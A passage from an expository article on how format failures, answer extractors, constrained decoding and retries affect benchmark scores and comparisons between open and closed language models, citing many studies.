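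A readable JSON record with half the required fields scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Because many outputs earn partial credit like this, an average of 75% doesn't mean that one output in four is wrong, despite the headline. A reader also can't attribute a fifth of the 10-point gap to syntax, because an unreadable output can lose the points for keywords or images too. The test program has to read a record or display a page before it can check them fully.

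The comparison depends on the choice of models as well as the scores. Jiang and colleagues tested five open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Mini, Phi-4 Mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The six closed models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-mini, and o1-mini averaged 75.58. The gap fairly describes small open models from 2024 and early 2025, but the University of Waterloo's summary presents it as a gap between open models in general and the best available models.

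### Splitting an accuracy gap

When a closed model scores higher than an open one, a reader may want to know how much of the gap comes from unusable answers. Let the closed model c have valid rate v_c and valid-only accuracy a_c, and let the open model o have v_o and a_o. Strict accuracy is the product of the two, so the gap is

v_c a_c − v_o a_o = v̄ (a_c − a_o) + ā (v_c − v_o),

where v̄ = (v_c + v_o)/2 is the mean valid rate and ā = (a_c + a_o)/2 is the mean valid-only accuracy. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the equation, because the mixed terms cancel. The term v̄ (a_c − a_o) is the part of the gap due to accuracy on usable answers, and ā (v_c − v_o) is the part due to unusable answers.

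Suppose the closed model has v = 0.99 and a = 0.80, and the open model has v = 0.85 and a = 0.72. Their strict accuracies are 79.2% and 61.2%, a gap of 18.0 points. The means are v̄ = 0.92 and ā = 0.76, so

- accuracy on usable answers contributes 0.92 × 0.08 = 7.4 points
- unusable answers contribute 0.76 × 0.14 = 10.6 points

Unusable answers thus account for 59% of the gap. The formula uses the mean of the two models' accuracies so that neither model serves as the standard. Valuing each additional usable answer at the open model's accuracy would give 0.72 × 0.14 = 10.1 points, and using the closed model's accuracy would give 11.2.

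The split doesn't predict what the open model would score if it answered every question in the right format, because that depends on how many of its unusable answers would have been right. Even if all of them had been right, its full accuracy would be 76.2%, below the closed model's minimum of 79.2%. So in this example the closed model is certainly ahead in full accuracy, by between 3 and 19 points.

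The formula also limits how much of the gap failures can explain. Their contribution is the difference in failure rates multiplied by mean accuracy, which is at most 1. If the failure rates differ by two points, unusable answers can explain at most two points of the gap. At a mean accuracy of 70%, the failure rates would have to differ by about seven points to explain half of a 10-point gap.

Yu and colleagues exclude unusable answers from accuracy, so their scores are valid-only. On responsibility questions with the step-by-step prompt, Grok 4.3 scored 57.75% with no failures, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.90% with a valid rate of 87.83%. The gap in strict accuracy, which counts unusable answers as wrong, is 22.7 points. Llama's unusable answers contribute 5.9 of those points, so about three quarters of the gap would remain in this accounting without them. GPT-OSS 120B had no failures under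 the same prompt, so unusable answers don't contribute to its 3.9-point gap to Grok.

The same calculation works approximately for whole groups. Since 1.51% of all responses were unusable and 23 of the 32 models were open, the open group's average failure rate was at most 2.1%, even if the other nine models never failed. If each group is treated as a single model, with average accuracies of 54.50% and 38.64% on responsibility, unusable answers account for at most 1.0 of the 16.7 points between them.

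### Comparing models on the same questions

The two models' valid-only accuracies are calculated on different sets of questions. If a model fails mostly on hard questions, the remaining ones are easier, which inflates its valid-only accuracy. Comparing the models only on questions to which both gave usable answers corrects for this.

The table extends the example to 1,000 questions, with invented counts that match the rates above.

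| Questions | Number | Closed model right | Open model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gave a usable answer | 845 | 727 (86%) | 608 (72%) |
| Only the closed model did | 145 | 65 (45%) | – |
| Only the open model did | 5 | – | 4 |
| Neither did | 5 | – | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 792 | 612 |

On the 845 questions that both models answered usably, the closed model leads by 14 points, more than the 8 points that the valid-only accuracies suggest. The closed model got only 45% right on the questions where only the open model failed to give a usable answer, which shows that these were harder. Of the closed model's lead of 180 correct answers, 119 come from the shared questions and 61 from questions that only one model answered usably. Counted this way, unusable answers account for 6.1 points of the gap instead of 10.6. With other counts, the correction could go in the opposite direction, so the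 overall rates are not enough without a question-by-question comparison.

A score on shared questions leaves out many of the hard ones, so it should not replace the benchmark score. The shared set also shrinks as more models are compared. If ten models each failed on their own random 10% of questions, only about 35% would have a usable answer from all ten. Comparing two models at a time keeps far more questions.

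Two models can be compared on different questions without anyone noticing, as seems to have happened in NumPert. On unaltered true claims, Aarnes and Setty report 87.32% for Llama 3.3 70B and 80.00% for GPT-4o, and they conclude that open models did slightly better on these claims. The full set has 260 such claims, and GPT-4o's score is exactly 208 out of 260. No whole number of correct answers out of 260 gives 87.32%, but 186 out of 213 does, so Llama's score seems to come from a smaller set. Llama still led on matched questions. When Aarnes and Setty rewrote the numbers in 213 true claims as words, Llama got 86.4% right and GPT-4o got 80.3%.

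Dropping unusable answers can create the same kind of mismatch. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mode scored 81.44% on a set of 170 claims with rounded numbers. No whole number of correct answers out of 170 gives that percentage, but 136 out of 167 does, so the score apparently leaves out three claims that counted toward the scores of models without failures.

### When failures matter to the comparison

Unusable answers are likely to explain much of a gap between open and closed models when the open model is small, old or trained for a specialist subject, and when the extractor is strict. Several of these conditions often occur together. In Polzak and colleagues' strictly marked test on medical reviews, for example, a model that gave valid answers 60% of the time, with average accuracy on those answers, would lose about 23 points.

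A pipeline that suits only some models can have the same effect on a large, recent model. Gemma 4 31B, for example, rose at least three places on every benchmark when Berriche and colleagues standardised the test set-up.

Failures usually have little effect on the comparison between an open and a closed model when both are large and recent, the answer format is simple, and the token budget leaves room for reasoning. For example, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 3 27B almost never failed in Yu and colleagues' test. A closed model can even lose more points to failures than an open one, as Claude Opus 5 did in Han and colleagues' test of web-page editing.

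The evidence is thinnest for the largest open models of 2026. LIFT shows that some of them follow detailed instructions at least as well as closed models, but it does not report unusable answers. Studies that report unusable answers rarely publish accuracy on shared questions, so readers cannot tell whether the questions with unusable answers were harder than the rest.

Most comparisons test how the models were run as well as their weights. Aarnes and Setty ran compressed versions of the open models in Ollama, and Yu and colleagues also used Ollama for their 23 open models. In both studies, the closed models ran on services that their makers had set up for them. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama's default settings alone can lower a model's score by many points. A difference in failure rates under these conditions shows what a user can expect from Ollama and a commercial service, but it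 may overstate the difference between the models themselves.

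## What happens to scores when the required format is enforced?

Testers can bring the failure rate close to zero without retraining the model. They can compare the probabilities of the listed options, block every token that would break the format, or send a faulty response back to the model with an error message. These methods change what the score measures, and some turn unusable answers into wrong ones.

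### Reading probabilities instead of text

Suppose the prompt for the planet question (A Mars, B Jupiter, C Venus, D Saturn) ends with "Answer:". The table gives invented probabilities for the next token.

| Next token | Probability | Logarithm | Probability if only A–D are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | −0.51 | – |
| B | 0.18 | −1.71 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.06 | −2.81 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.17 |
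| C | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.03 |
| All others | 0.10 | – | – |

Log-probability scoring compares the log-probabilities of the four answer letters and records the highest, here B. If an option has several tokens, the program adds their log-probabilities. The model's most probable next token is "The", so under greedy decoding it would have started a sentence, and a strict extractor would have found no answer in it.

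Log-probability scoring can also misread a model's answer. If "A" had a probability of 0.20 because the model often began its answer with "A gas giant like Jupiter", the program would record option A, Mars.

Berriche and colleagues compared this method with scoring generated text for eight open models on RedSage-Bench, their largest cybersecurity benchmark. The table shows five of these models, along with their scores in the standardised re-run. The scores for generated text use the pattern extractor, and Qwen3.6's comes from the run without the line-break stop.

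| Model | Generated text | Log-probability | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 85.9% | 59.2% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 25.5% | 26.7% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.1% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 79.0% | 73.8% | 75.1% |

The two methods differed by less than two points for half of the eight models. They differed by 41 points for Gemma 4 and 27 points for Qwen3.6, with a different method scoring higher for each. The re-run suggests that the higher score was closer to what each of these two models could do. But taking the higher score is not a safe rule, because GPT-OSS scored near chance with both methods and 84.7% in the re-run.

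Neither scoring generated text nor scoring log-probabilities gives a model's true accuracy. Scoring generated text also tests whether the model finishes with an answer that the extractor can read, which Gemma 4 often failed to do in the original set-up. Log-probability scoring tests which answer letter the model gives the highest probability before it has written anything. This probably put Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS at a disadvantage, since both normally reason first. But on 100 MMLU questions, log-probability scoring raised Qwen3.6's score from 57% to 80%, so the effect is hard to predict even for a single model.

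Anyone who runs an open model can read its probabilities. Berriche and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of this comparison because the companies' services did not return the probabilities they needed. A ranking that compares log-probability scores for open models with scores based on generated answers for closed ones would therefore mix two measurements.

### One step of constrained decoding

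In constrained decoding, the model still writes its answer, but at each step the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. This is called masking. For an allowed token,

masked probability = original probability / Z,

where Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens. If the format allows only a letter from A to D, Z is 0.30 in the example above, and the probability of B rises from 0.18 to 0.60. After the letter, the mask allows only the stop marker. For a JSON record, it would first allow only an opening brace, then the name of the first field, and so on.

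With greedy decoding and a one-letter answer, enforcing the format selects the same letter as log-probability scoring. The results can differ when the format allows reasoning before the answer.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot make the right answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the format allows the right answer. Under these conditions, masking divides the probability of the right answer by Z at each step, and Z is never more than 1.

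The proof assumes strict scoring, which counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. Under this scoring, masking raises the chance of a correct mark in the example from 18% to 60%. But if 90% of the responses that begin with "The" go on to name Jupiter, a human reader would accept at least 0.18 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 72% of the unmasked responses, more than the 60% that masking achieves. Masking can raise strict accuracy while reducing the number of responses that contain the right answer.

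### Do format requirements harm reasoning?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues started a dispute about whether required formats make models reason worse. They tested five open and closed models in plain text and in structured formats, and had a language model extract the answers so that formatting errors would have little effect on scores. Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% on GSM8K in plain text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 89% in all three cases.

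Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, but some of their results suggest other causes. In OpenAI's JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response to a task about joining the last letters of words put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. GPT-4o mini did better on all three reasoning tasks with a strictly enforced schema (a specification of the record's fields) than with the looser JSON mode. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7% with the schema and 87.0% with JSON mode, compared with 94.6% in plain text. In classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat plain text, perhaps because it kept the model to the listed answers.

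Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 reply in which dottxt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, objected that the comparisons between constrained and unconstrained output were unfair. A fair test has to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. They asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without masking, and counted right answers even when the format was wrong. The table gives averages over all models, tests and formats.

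| Condition | Output in the required format | Right answer in any format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Requesting a format lowered scores by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Masking removed most of the format failures but did not increase the number of correct answers. The valid rate stayed below 100%, presumably because some responses reached the token budget before the record was complete.

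Individual models differ from the averages. For OLMo 3 7B, requesting a format lowered the score by 3.5 points, and enforcing it through masking lowered it by another 3.2. Part of the apparent loss can also come from the extractor. When Lee and colleagues replaced their rule-based scorer for mathematics with a judge model, the average loss on that test fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format, but the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that four closed models are too few to show a general difference between open and closed models. The open models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters.

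GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell from 88.9% in free text to about 30% when masking enforced XML. Requesting XML without masking lowered the score by less than three points. Under the mask, the model sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. These responses had the right structure but contained no solution, so a failure rate based on structure alone would not count them.

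The open models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned before formatting. Lee and colleagues had the models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second request, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Turning on a reasoning mode improved accuracy in 43 but reduced it in 11.

### What masking adds to a score

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and required format stayed the same. They tested ten open models and used an eleventh only to convert other models' answers. When Gemma 2 9B had to reason and answer within a JSON record, masking raised its GSM8K score from 0% to 86.7%.

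Most of that gain came from making answers readable. Without masking, only 0.2% of Gemma's responses were valid records, yet it scored 83.6% when it reasoned freely and another model then put the answer into JSON. A correct record inside a code fence (the pair of markers that makes chat software display text as code) also counted as invalid, though a more tolerant extractor could have accepted it without masking. Qwen3.5 9B, which already wrote valid records 98.2% of the time, gained only 0.7 points.

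These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, so their scores could rise when more answers were readable, even if reasoning got slightly worse. Both groups attribute most of the difference between JSON and free text to the prompt.

Some masks also include information about the answer. On a task that requires joining the last letters of words, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON record. Enforcing JSON alone left the score unchanged, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one example from the study, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". With the four-letter mask, it answered "oyaa". Any extractor could have read the original answer, so the mask corrected the answer itself rather than a formatting error. The higher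 score therefore reflects the tester's knowledge that the answer has four letters as well as the model's ability.

A valid record can still be wrong. In a harder version with eight names, JSON enforcement raised Llama 3 8B's rate of valid records from 0% to 100% but its accuracy only from 0% to 1.8%. Without masking, SmolLM3 3B wrote valid records 97.6% of the time but got every answer wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters are particularly at risk because following a schema uses a substantial part of their capacity.

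The same problem occurs when models extract facts from text. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on converting emails, such as requests for sick leave, into JSON records. Every prompt in this comparison included the schema and an example. The table shows totals over all models.

| Outcome | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
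| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Completely correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcement almost eliminated failed outputs but slightly reduced the number of correct records. Wrong values increased, partly because a failed output has no values to check, while a recovered one can have several wrong ones. This cannot explain the results for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Only one of its 995 outputs failed before enforcement, but its correct records fell from 433 to 364.

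### Examples and repeated instructions

A tester can also try to improve compliance through the prompt. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NAACL conference in 2025) measured how much accuracy depends on the requested format. Its "systematic" score is strict accuracy, and its "estimated true" score is strict accuracy divided by the valid rate, which is the same as valid-only accuracy.

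This score can be too high when failures occur mainly on hard questions. Do and colleagues check whether each result has enough usable answers to keep sampling error small, and 78% pass, but that check does not detect this problem.

They define format bias as the variance of the estimated true scores across formats. For k formats with scores e₁, …, e_k and mean ē,

format bias = [(e₁ − ē)² + … + (e_k − ē)²] / k.

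A model that scores the same in every format has a bias of zero, but Mistral 7B averaged 58.7% when it had to give the letter of an option and 4.2% when it had to give the option's text. The second score is far below what guessing would achieve, so it probably does not measure how well Mistral could answer the questions. One possible reason is that the formula assigns a score of zero when no response follows the format, although accuracy among valid responses is undefined in that case.

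Adding worked examples to the prompt or repeating the format instruction substantially reduced the bias. Do and colleagues also tried fine-tuning. Their methods cut the variance in GPT-3.5 Turbo's MMLU scores from 235.33 to 0.71 across seven ways of marking the final answer, such as bold type or double brackets. The standard deviation fell from about 15 percentage points to less than one.

A model can score the same in every required format and still score lower than it does in free text. Lee and colleagues found that examples and detailed descriptions of the format recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

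### Asking the model again

Software that uses a model's output often checks each response and retries if the check fails. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied this process in nine closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In each run, the model identified the people or things involved in a question, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer. The prompt specified a JSON schema for each of these three steps, but nothing enforced it during generation. After a failure, the program sent the model the error message and allowed up to three more attempts.

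Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed, but 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures. Excluding that model, 9.3% of attempts failed. The table shows how the failure rate depends on the unit counted.

| Failures as a share of | All nine models | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 24.3% | 100% |
| All attempts | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Steps, after up to four attempts | 0.9% | 5.1% |
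| Complete runs | 2.6% | 14.5% |

A benchmark that asks each question once measures the rate for first attempts, but a user who waits for a finished result is affected by the rate for runs and by how many attempts it takes to get that result. Haiku 4.5 needed 9.4 attempts per completed run; the minimum is three.

The failure rate per run can't be calculated from the failure rate per attempt without knowing how failures cluster. If every attempt failed independently with probability p, a step would fail four times in a row with probability p⁴, and a run of three steps would succeed with probability (1 − p⁴)³. For Haiku 4.5, p = 0.661 gives a success rate of 53%, but 86% of its runs succeeded. Its failures were concentrated in first attempts because all 475 came in a code fence, which the prompt forbade. After one error message, 240 of the 475 second attempts were valid.

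Every step that Haiku 4.5 never completed ended with text over a length limit. The code fence hid this problem at first because the program reported only that it could not read the JSON. Across all models, 48% of fenced records were valid once Verma removed the fence, and most of the others had a field that was too long. Reporting both errors at once might save attempts, but Verma did not test this. The study also did not include retries without an error message, so it does not show how much the message helped.

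The length limits also affected the failure rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 28 of 178 attempts, and 18 of those failures were outputs that were too long, such as notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same outputs against higher limits, only ten failed.

Verma checked only whether records met the schema, so the study does not show how many of the 948 completed runs produced a correct answer.

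## Is the failure rate a measure of a model's reliability?

The failure rate can measure a model's reliability if the benchmark uses the same prompt, format rules and software as the intended application, and if "reliable" means that the model gives an answer the application can read. Few benchmarks match an application this closely, and researchers also use "reliable" in other senses. A failure rate is weak evidence of whether a model answers consistently and doesn't show whether its answers are correct.

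### Three meanings of reliability

A measuring instrument is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. Berriche and colleagues use the word this way and treat reliability as a property of the benchmark, not of the model. They distinguish it from construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what its developers claim. They want benchmarks to publish the share of invalid responses as a reliability statistic, alongside the stability of the rankings. On this reading, a high failure rate is a reason to doubt the benchmark's reliability.

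In engineering, a system is reliable if it works when someone needs to use it. Hariprasad has this meaning in mind when arguing that a model with many unusable answers cannot be a dependable tool for clinical decisions, because the failures interrupt work and reduce clinicians' trust.

Reliability can also mean that a model answers consistently when someone rewords the question. Hariprasad also uses this meaning, and holds that a model whose answers change with the wording is unreliable, however accurate it is. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure a broader form of this consistency in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*.

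Researchers who count a failure rate against a model generally mean that the model doesn't work when needed. This is different from whether its answers are consistent or repeatable. A model that replies "B, Jupiter" to the planet question in every run and under every wording is perfectly consistent, but an exact-match extractor gives it a failure rate of 100%. A useless model that always replies "A" is just as consistent and has a failure rate of 0%.

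### The argument in premises

The argument from a high failure rate to an undependable model needs three premises:

1. An unusable answer is a failure for the user.
2. The format that the benchmark demands resembles what real use demands.
3. A model's failure rate is stable across prompts, extractors and hosts, so the rate in one set-up predicts the rate in another.

An unusable answer is a failure for the user when the model's output feeds other software, because a program that accepts only a letter cannot process any other response. A person, however, can often read the answer without trouble. When Llama 3 70B left out the required last line on GSM8K, 95% of those responses were still right.

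Even there, an unusable answer usually does less damage than a wrong one. The program can detect that the letter is missing and then ask again or pass the question to a person, but it can't detect a plausible wrong letter. Hariprasad's results on MedQA show how much this matters. Averaged over the five wordings, Llama 3.2 gave 45.7% right answers and 53.5% wrong ones. Phi-3 Mini gave 41.2% right and 48.3% wrong, and the rest of its answers were unusable. Let a wrong answer cost w and an unusable one u. Phi-3 Mini then does less harm per 100 questions if

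48.3w + 10.5u < 53.5w + 0.8u,

which means u < 0.54w. If an unusable answer costs a clinic less than about half as much as a wrong one, the model with the much higher failure rate is the better choice. With 200 questions the difference in wrong answers is within sampling error, so this is no recommendation of Phi-3 Mini. But a ranking by failure rate would have settled the matter without looking at wrong answers at all, and these were far more common.

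A benchmark's format may not resemble real use. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to test compliance with an output format. Hariprasad acknowledges that exam questions may not reflect real clinical conversations, which often call for open-ended reasoning about a particular patient. A clinic would also have little reason to cut off every reply after ten tokens.

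Application developers can test a prompt before releasing it and change it if the model handles it badly. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised EvoLlama's compliance on protein questions to nearly 100%. Rong and colleagues accept, based on this result, that tests without examples may underestimate specialist models.

They still have a good reason to care about format. They want models that can assist protein research, which they say requires following a researcher's complex instructions precisely. A model that can't put a letter in a numbered entry is unlikely to manage a more elaborate record. This reasoning is strongest for a model that keeps failing after reasonable help, so it applies much better to Evolla, which seldom followed the layout even with an example, than to EvoLlama.

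The weakest premise is that the rate is stable. The same model's rate can change greatly with the prompt, the extractor or the host. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, never failed in Polzak and colleagues' strictly marked medical test but failed on 63% of the multiple-choice questions in CTI-Bench.

A model's failure rate can vary a great deal by topic, even when the prompt structure and required layout stay the same. In Rong and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 32B followed the layout in 41% of responses about cofactors (helper molecules that some proteins need) and in 96% of those about molecular functions, while GPT-4o's compliance ranged from 70% to 98.5%. Neither model has a single failure rate that a user could apply to a new task.

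A failure rate measured with a single prompt doesn't show how a model would do with a different one. In Berriche and colleagues' audit, six of the ten models handled the placeholder in CyberMetric's prompt, and the other four did not. Users write clumsy prompts too, so a model that handles them is more dependable than one that needs carefully written prompts. To find out which models can handle them, a tester has to run each model with several realistic prompts and report the range of failure rates.

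### Should format count in a test of knowledge?

Yu and colleagues, who developed xFinder, think the failure rate should not be treated as a measure of a model's reliability. They consider it a scoring error to mark a response wrong when it answers the question in an unexpected form. They also think it unreasonable to count a response as an error when it doesn't answer the question at all, because the test is meant to measure a model's knowledge and reasoning, "not merely its following ability".

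Some models may have adapted to the formats that common extractors recognise, which Yu and colleagues discuss, along with leaked test questions, as a threat to fair evaluation. If so, a low failure rate would partly reflect preparation for benchmarks, and it might not carry over to a format that a company designed for its own software.

*EuroLLM-22B* reports IFEval separately from knowledge tests marked without regard to format. Mistral 3.2 24B scored 77.3% on MMLU and 65.7% on IFEval, while the smaller OLMo 3 7B scored 69.3% on MMLU and 75.5% on IFEval. A single score combining the two would hide that Mistral did better on knowledge and OLMo did better on following instructions.

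Hariprasad, on the other hand, argues that medical knowledge has no practical use if a model can't express it in the form a workflow requires. The main example is Meditron, a model with extra medical training. Rong and colleagues also call instruction following "a foundational skill" and say its absence is one reason specialist models lag behind general ones. Both are right that someone choosing a model for a particular piece of software has to consider format.

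The positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. To measure what a model knows, researchers should accept answers in any readable form. Developers deciding whether a model will work in a product should count format failures, using the product's own prompt and software to measure them.

Yu and colleagues go too far with responses that contain no answer, though. If these drop out of the average instead of counting as errors, a model can raise its accuracy by not answering hard questions. A test of knowledge can accept an answer with a misplaced letter and still count a missing answer as an error, unless the answer is missing because the request failed or the token budget was too short.

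Hariprasad, by contrast, infers too much about what Meditron can do from one set-up, which included no examples of what an answer should look like.

### Consistent and wrong

Hariprasad also measured consistency, which makes it possible to check whether models that seldom fail are reliable in other ways. For each question, the consistency score is the number of responses that match the most common answer, divided by the number of wordings:

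C = (responses that match the most common answer) / 5.

If a model answers B, B, D, B and A, its score is 3/5, or 0.6. The models generated all responses at a temperature of 0, so differences between responses should come from the wording, not random sampling.

How the consistency score treats unusable answers affects the comparison. On PubMedQA, Meditron gave only ten usable answers in 1,000 and scored 0.010. It would have scored close to 1 if "unusable" had counted as an answer like any other. The published figure fits a rule under which an unusable answer never matches any other answer, but the program still divides by five. Under that rule, a model's average score can't exceed its valid rate, and dividing the score by the valid rate gives the share of usable answers that match the most common one. The table applies this calculation to MedQA.

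| Model | Consistency score | Usable answers that match the most common one | Same answer under all five wordings | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.888 | 91% | 63.5% | 40.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.800 | 84% | 41.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.776 | 78% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 0.698 | 78% | 19.5% | 48.0% |
| Meditron (7B, not tuned) | 0.761 | 99% | 10.0% | 30.0% |

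Gemma 2 rarely failed and was the most consistent of the tuned models, but it was also the least accurate. On 77 of the 200 questions (38.5%), it gave the same wrong answer under all five wordings. One of these questions concerned a woman woken at night by chest pain. The right treatment was a nitrate, but Gemma 2 chose propranolol, a beta blocker, every time. Hariprasad calls this pattern "reliable incorrectness" and warns that a doctor who rephrases the question and gets the same reply may mistake the repetition for confidence. The warning is plausible, but the study did not test how doctors react.

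Gemma 2 was no more likely to be right when it gave the same answer to every wording of a question. It did so on 127 questions and was right on 50 of them (39%). On the other 73, its most common answer was right 30 times (41%).

Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 got its stability from the larger model that its developers used to train it, a method called distillation. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also used it for Llama 3.2, which changed its answers much more often.

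A model's failure rate can affect its consistency score, as results for Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 show. Hariprasad reports that Phi-3 Mini's consistency score on MedQA is significantly lower than Llama 3.2's (p = 0.0005). When only usable answers are counted, both models are 78% consistent. The same restriction removes the gap on PubMedQA and cuts it by about half on MedMCQA. Phi-3 Mini's lower score on MedQA therefore seems to come from its unusable answers, not from a greater tendency to change its answers.

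The same failures are hard to see in the accuracy column, which scores the most common of five answers, so usable answers can make up for an unusable one. Phi-3 Mini scores 48.0% this way, almost as much as Llama 3.2. When asked only once, in a randomly chosen wording, it answers correctly just 41.2% of the time.

Meditron's 99% is the oddest figure in the table because its usable answers almost always agreed across wordings, yet its accuracy was close to guessing. The high agreement may have arisen because the model gave the same letter for nearly every question, or because the extractor kept mistaking the article "A" for its choice.

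Hariprasad's results show that a model can have a low failure rate and high consistency and still be wrong more often than right. Hariprasad also concludes that consistency and accuracy are independent, but five models and three sets of questions are too few to establish that.

### When the instruction changes slightly

Dong and colleagues tested whether models that follow an instruction still follow it after small changes to the prompt. They started with the 541 prompts of IFEval and had a language model write nine variants of each, which another model checked for errors. One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words. Its variants are of three types, with three of each:

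- **Rewording:** the same request in other words.
- **Distractor:** the same request plus a compatible extra instruction, such as separating paragraphs with a blank line. The extra instruction doesn't affect the score.
- **Changed requirement or task:** for instance, around 450 words instead of at least 400.

The measure reliable@k is 1 for a group of k related prompts if the model satisfies all k, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over the 541 groups. When k = 1, this score equals ordinary accuracy on IFEval.

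The evaluation covered 26 open and 20 closed models. Each of the three middle columns in the table combines the original prompt with the three variants of one type.

| Model | Original only | With rewordings | With distractors | With changed requirements | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
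| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 84.3% | 77.8% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (open) | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Of all 46 models, GPT-5 had the smallest relative fall, at 18.3% (17.5 percentage points), and Qwen3 0.6B had the largest, at 61.8% (35.8 points). Pure rewording reduced performance least for all five models in the table. Much of the total fall therefore comes from prompts that ask for something slightly different or additional, so the fall measures more than whether a model answers a reworded question the same way.

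Some of the fall is also arithmetic. If a model passed each prompt independently with probability p, it would pass all ten with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.959¹⁰ = 66% for GPT-5 and 44% for Llama 3.3 70B. If a model always failed on the same groups of prompts, its score would not fall. Both models' scores lie between these extremes, so their failures cluster on certain requests but still depend partly on the wording.

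A small change to a prompt can make a model fail, even when the rest of the wording is identical. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied only the kind of limit and the number, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made Qwen3 8B fail on many prompts it had passed.

A score on one version of each prompt still predicts the order of the models fairly well. The published ranks for the 26 open models imply a rank correlation of about 0.88 between accuracy on the original prompts and reliable@10. There are exceptions, such as Gemma 3 27B, which rose from 17th to seventh. But the single score badly overstates how often a model will satisfy every version of a request.

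This is the closest available test of whether compliance under one prompt predicts compliance under another, but it doesn't measure failure rates on knowledge benchmarks. Most of IFEval's instructions have no counterpart in a multiple-choice test. The scores also don't measure content quality, so a poor blog post of the right length passes.

Models can be bad at predicting when they will fail to follow instructions. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B to rate from 0 to 9 how confident it was that it would follow a given prompt. In pairs of one prompt it followed and one it didn't, the ratings ranked the two correctly only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

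Checking the output works much better. When Qwen3 4B had three attempts at each prompt and a program selected one that met the requirements, it did better on all ten prompts than Llama 3.3 70B did with one attempt. An application can therefore be more dependable than the model inside it, if software can recognise a failure. An extractor can recognise a missing letter, but it could not have caught the error on any of the 77 questions where Gemma 2 repeated the same wrong letter.
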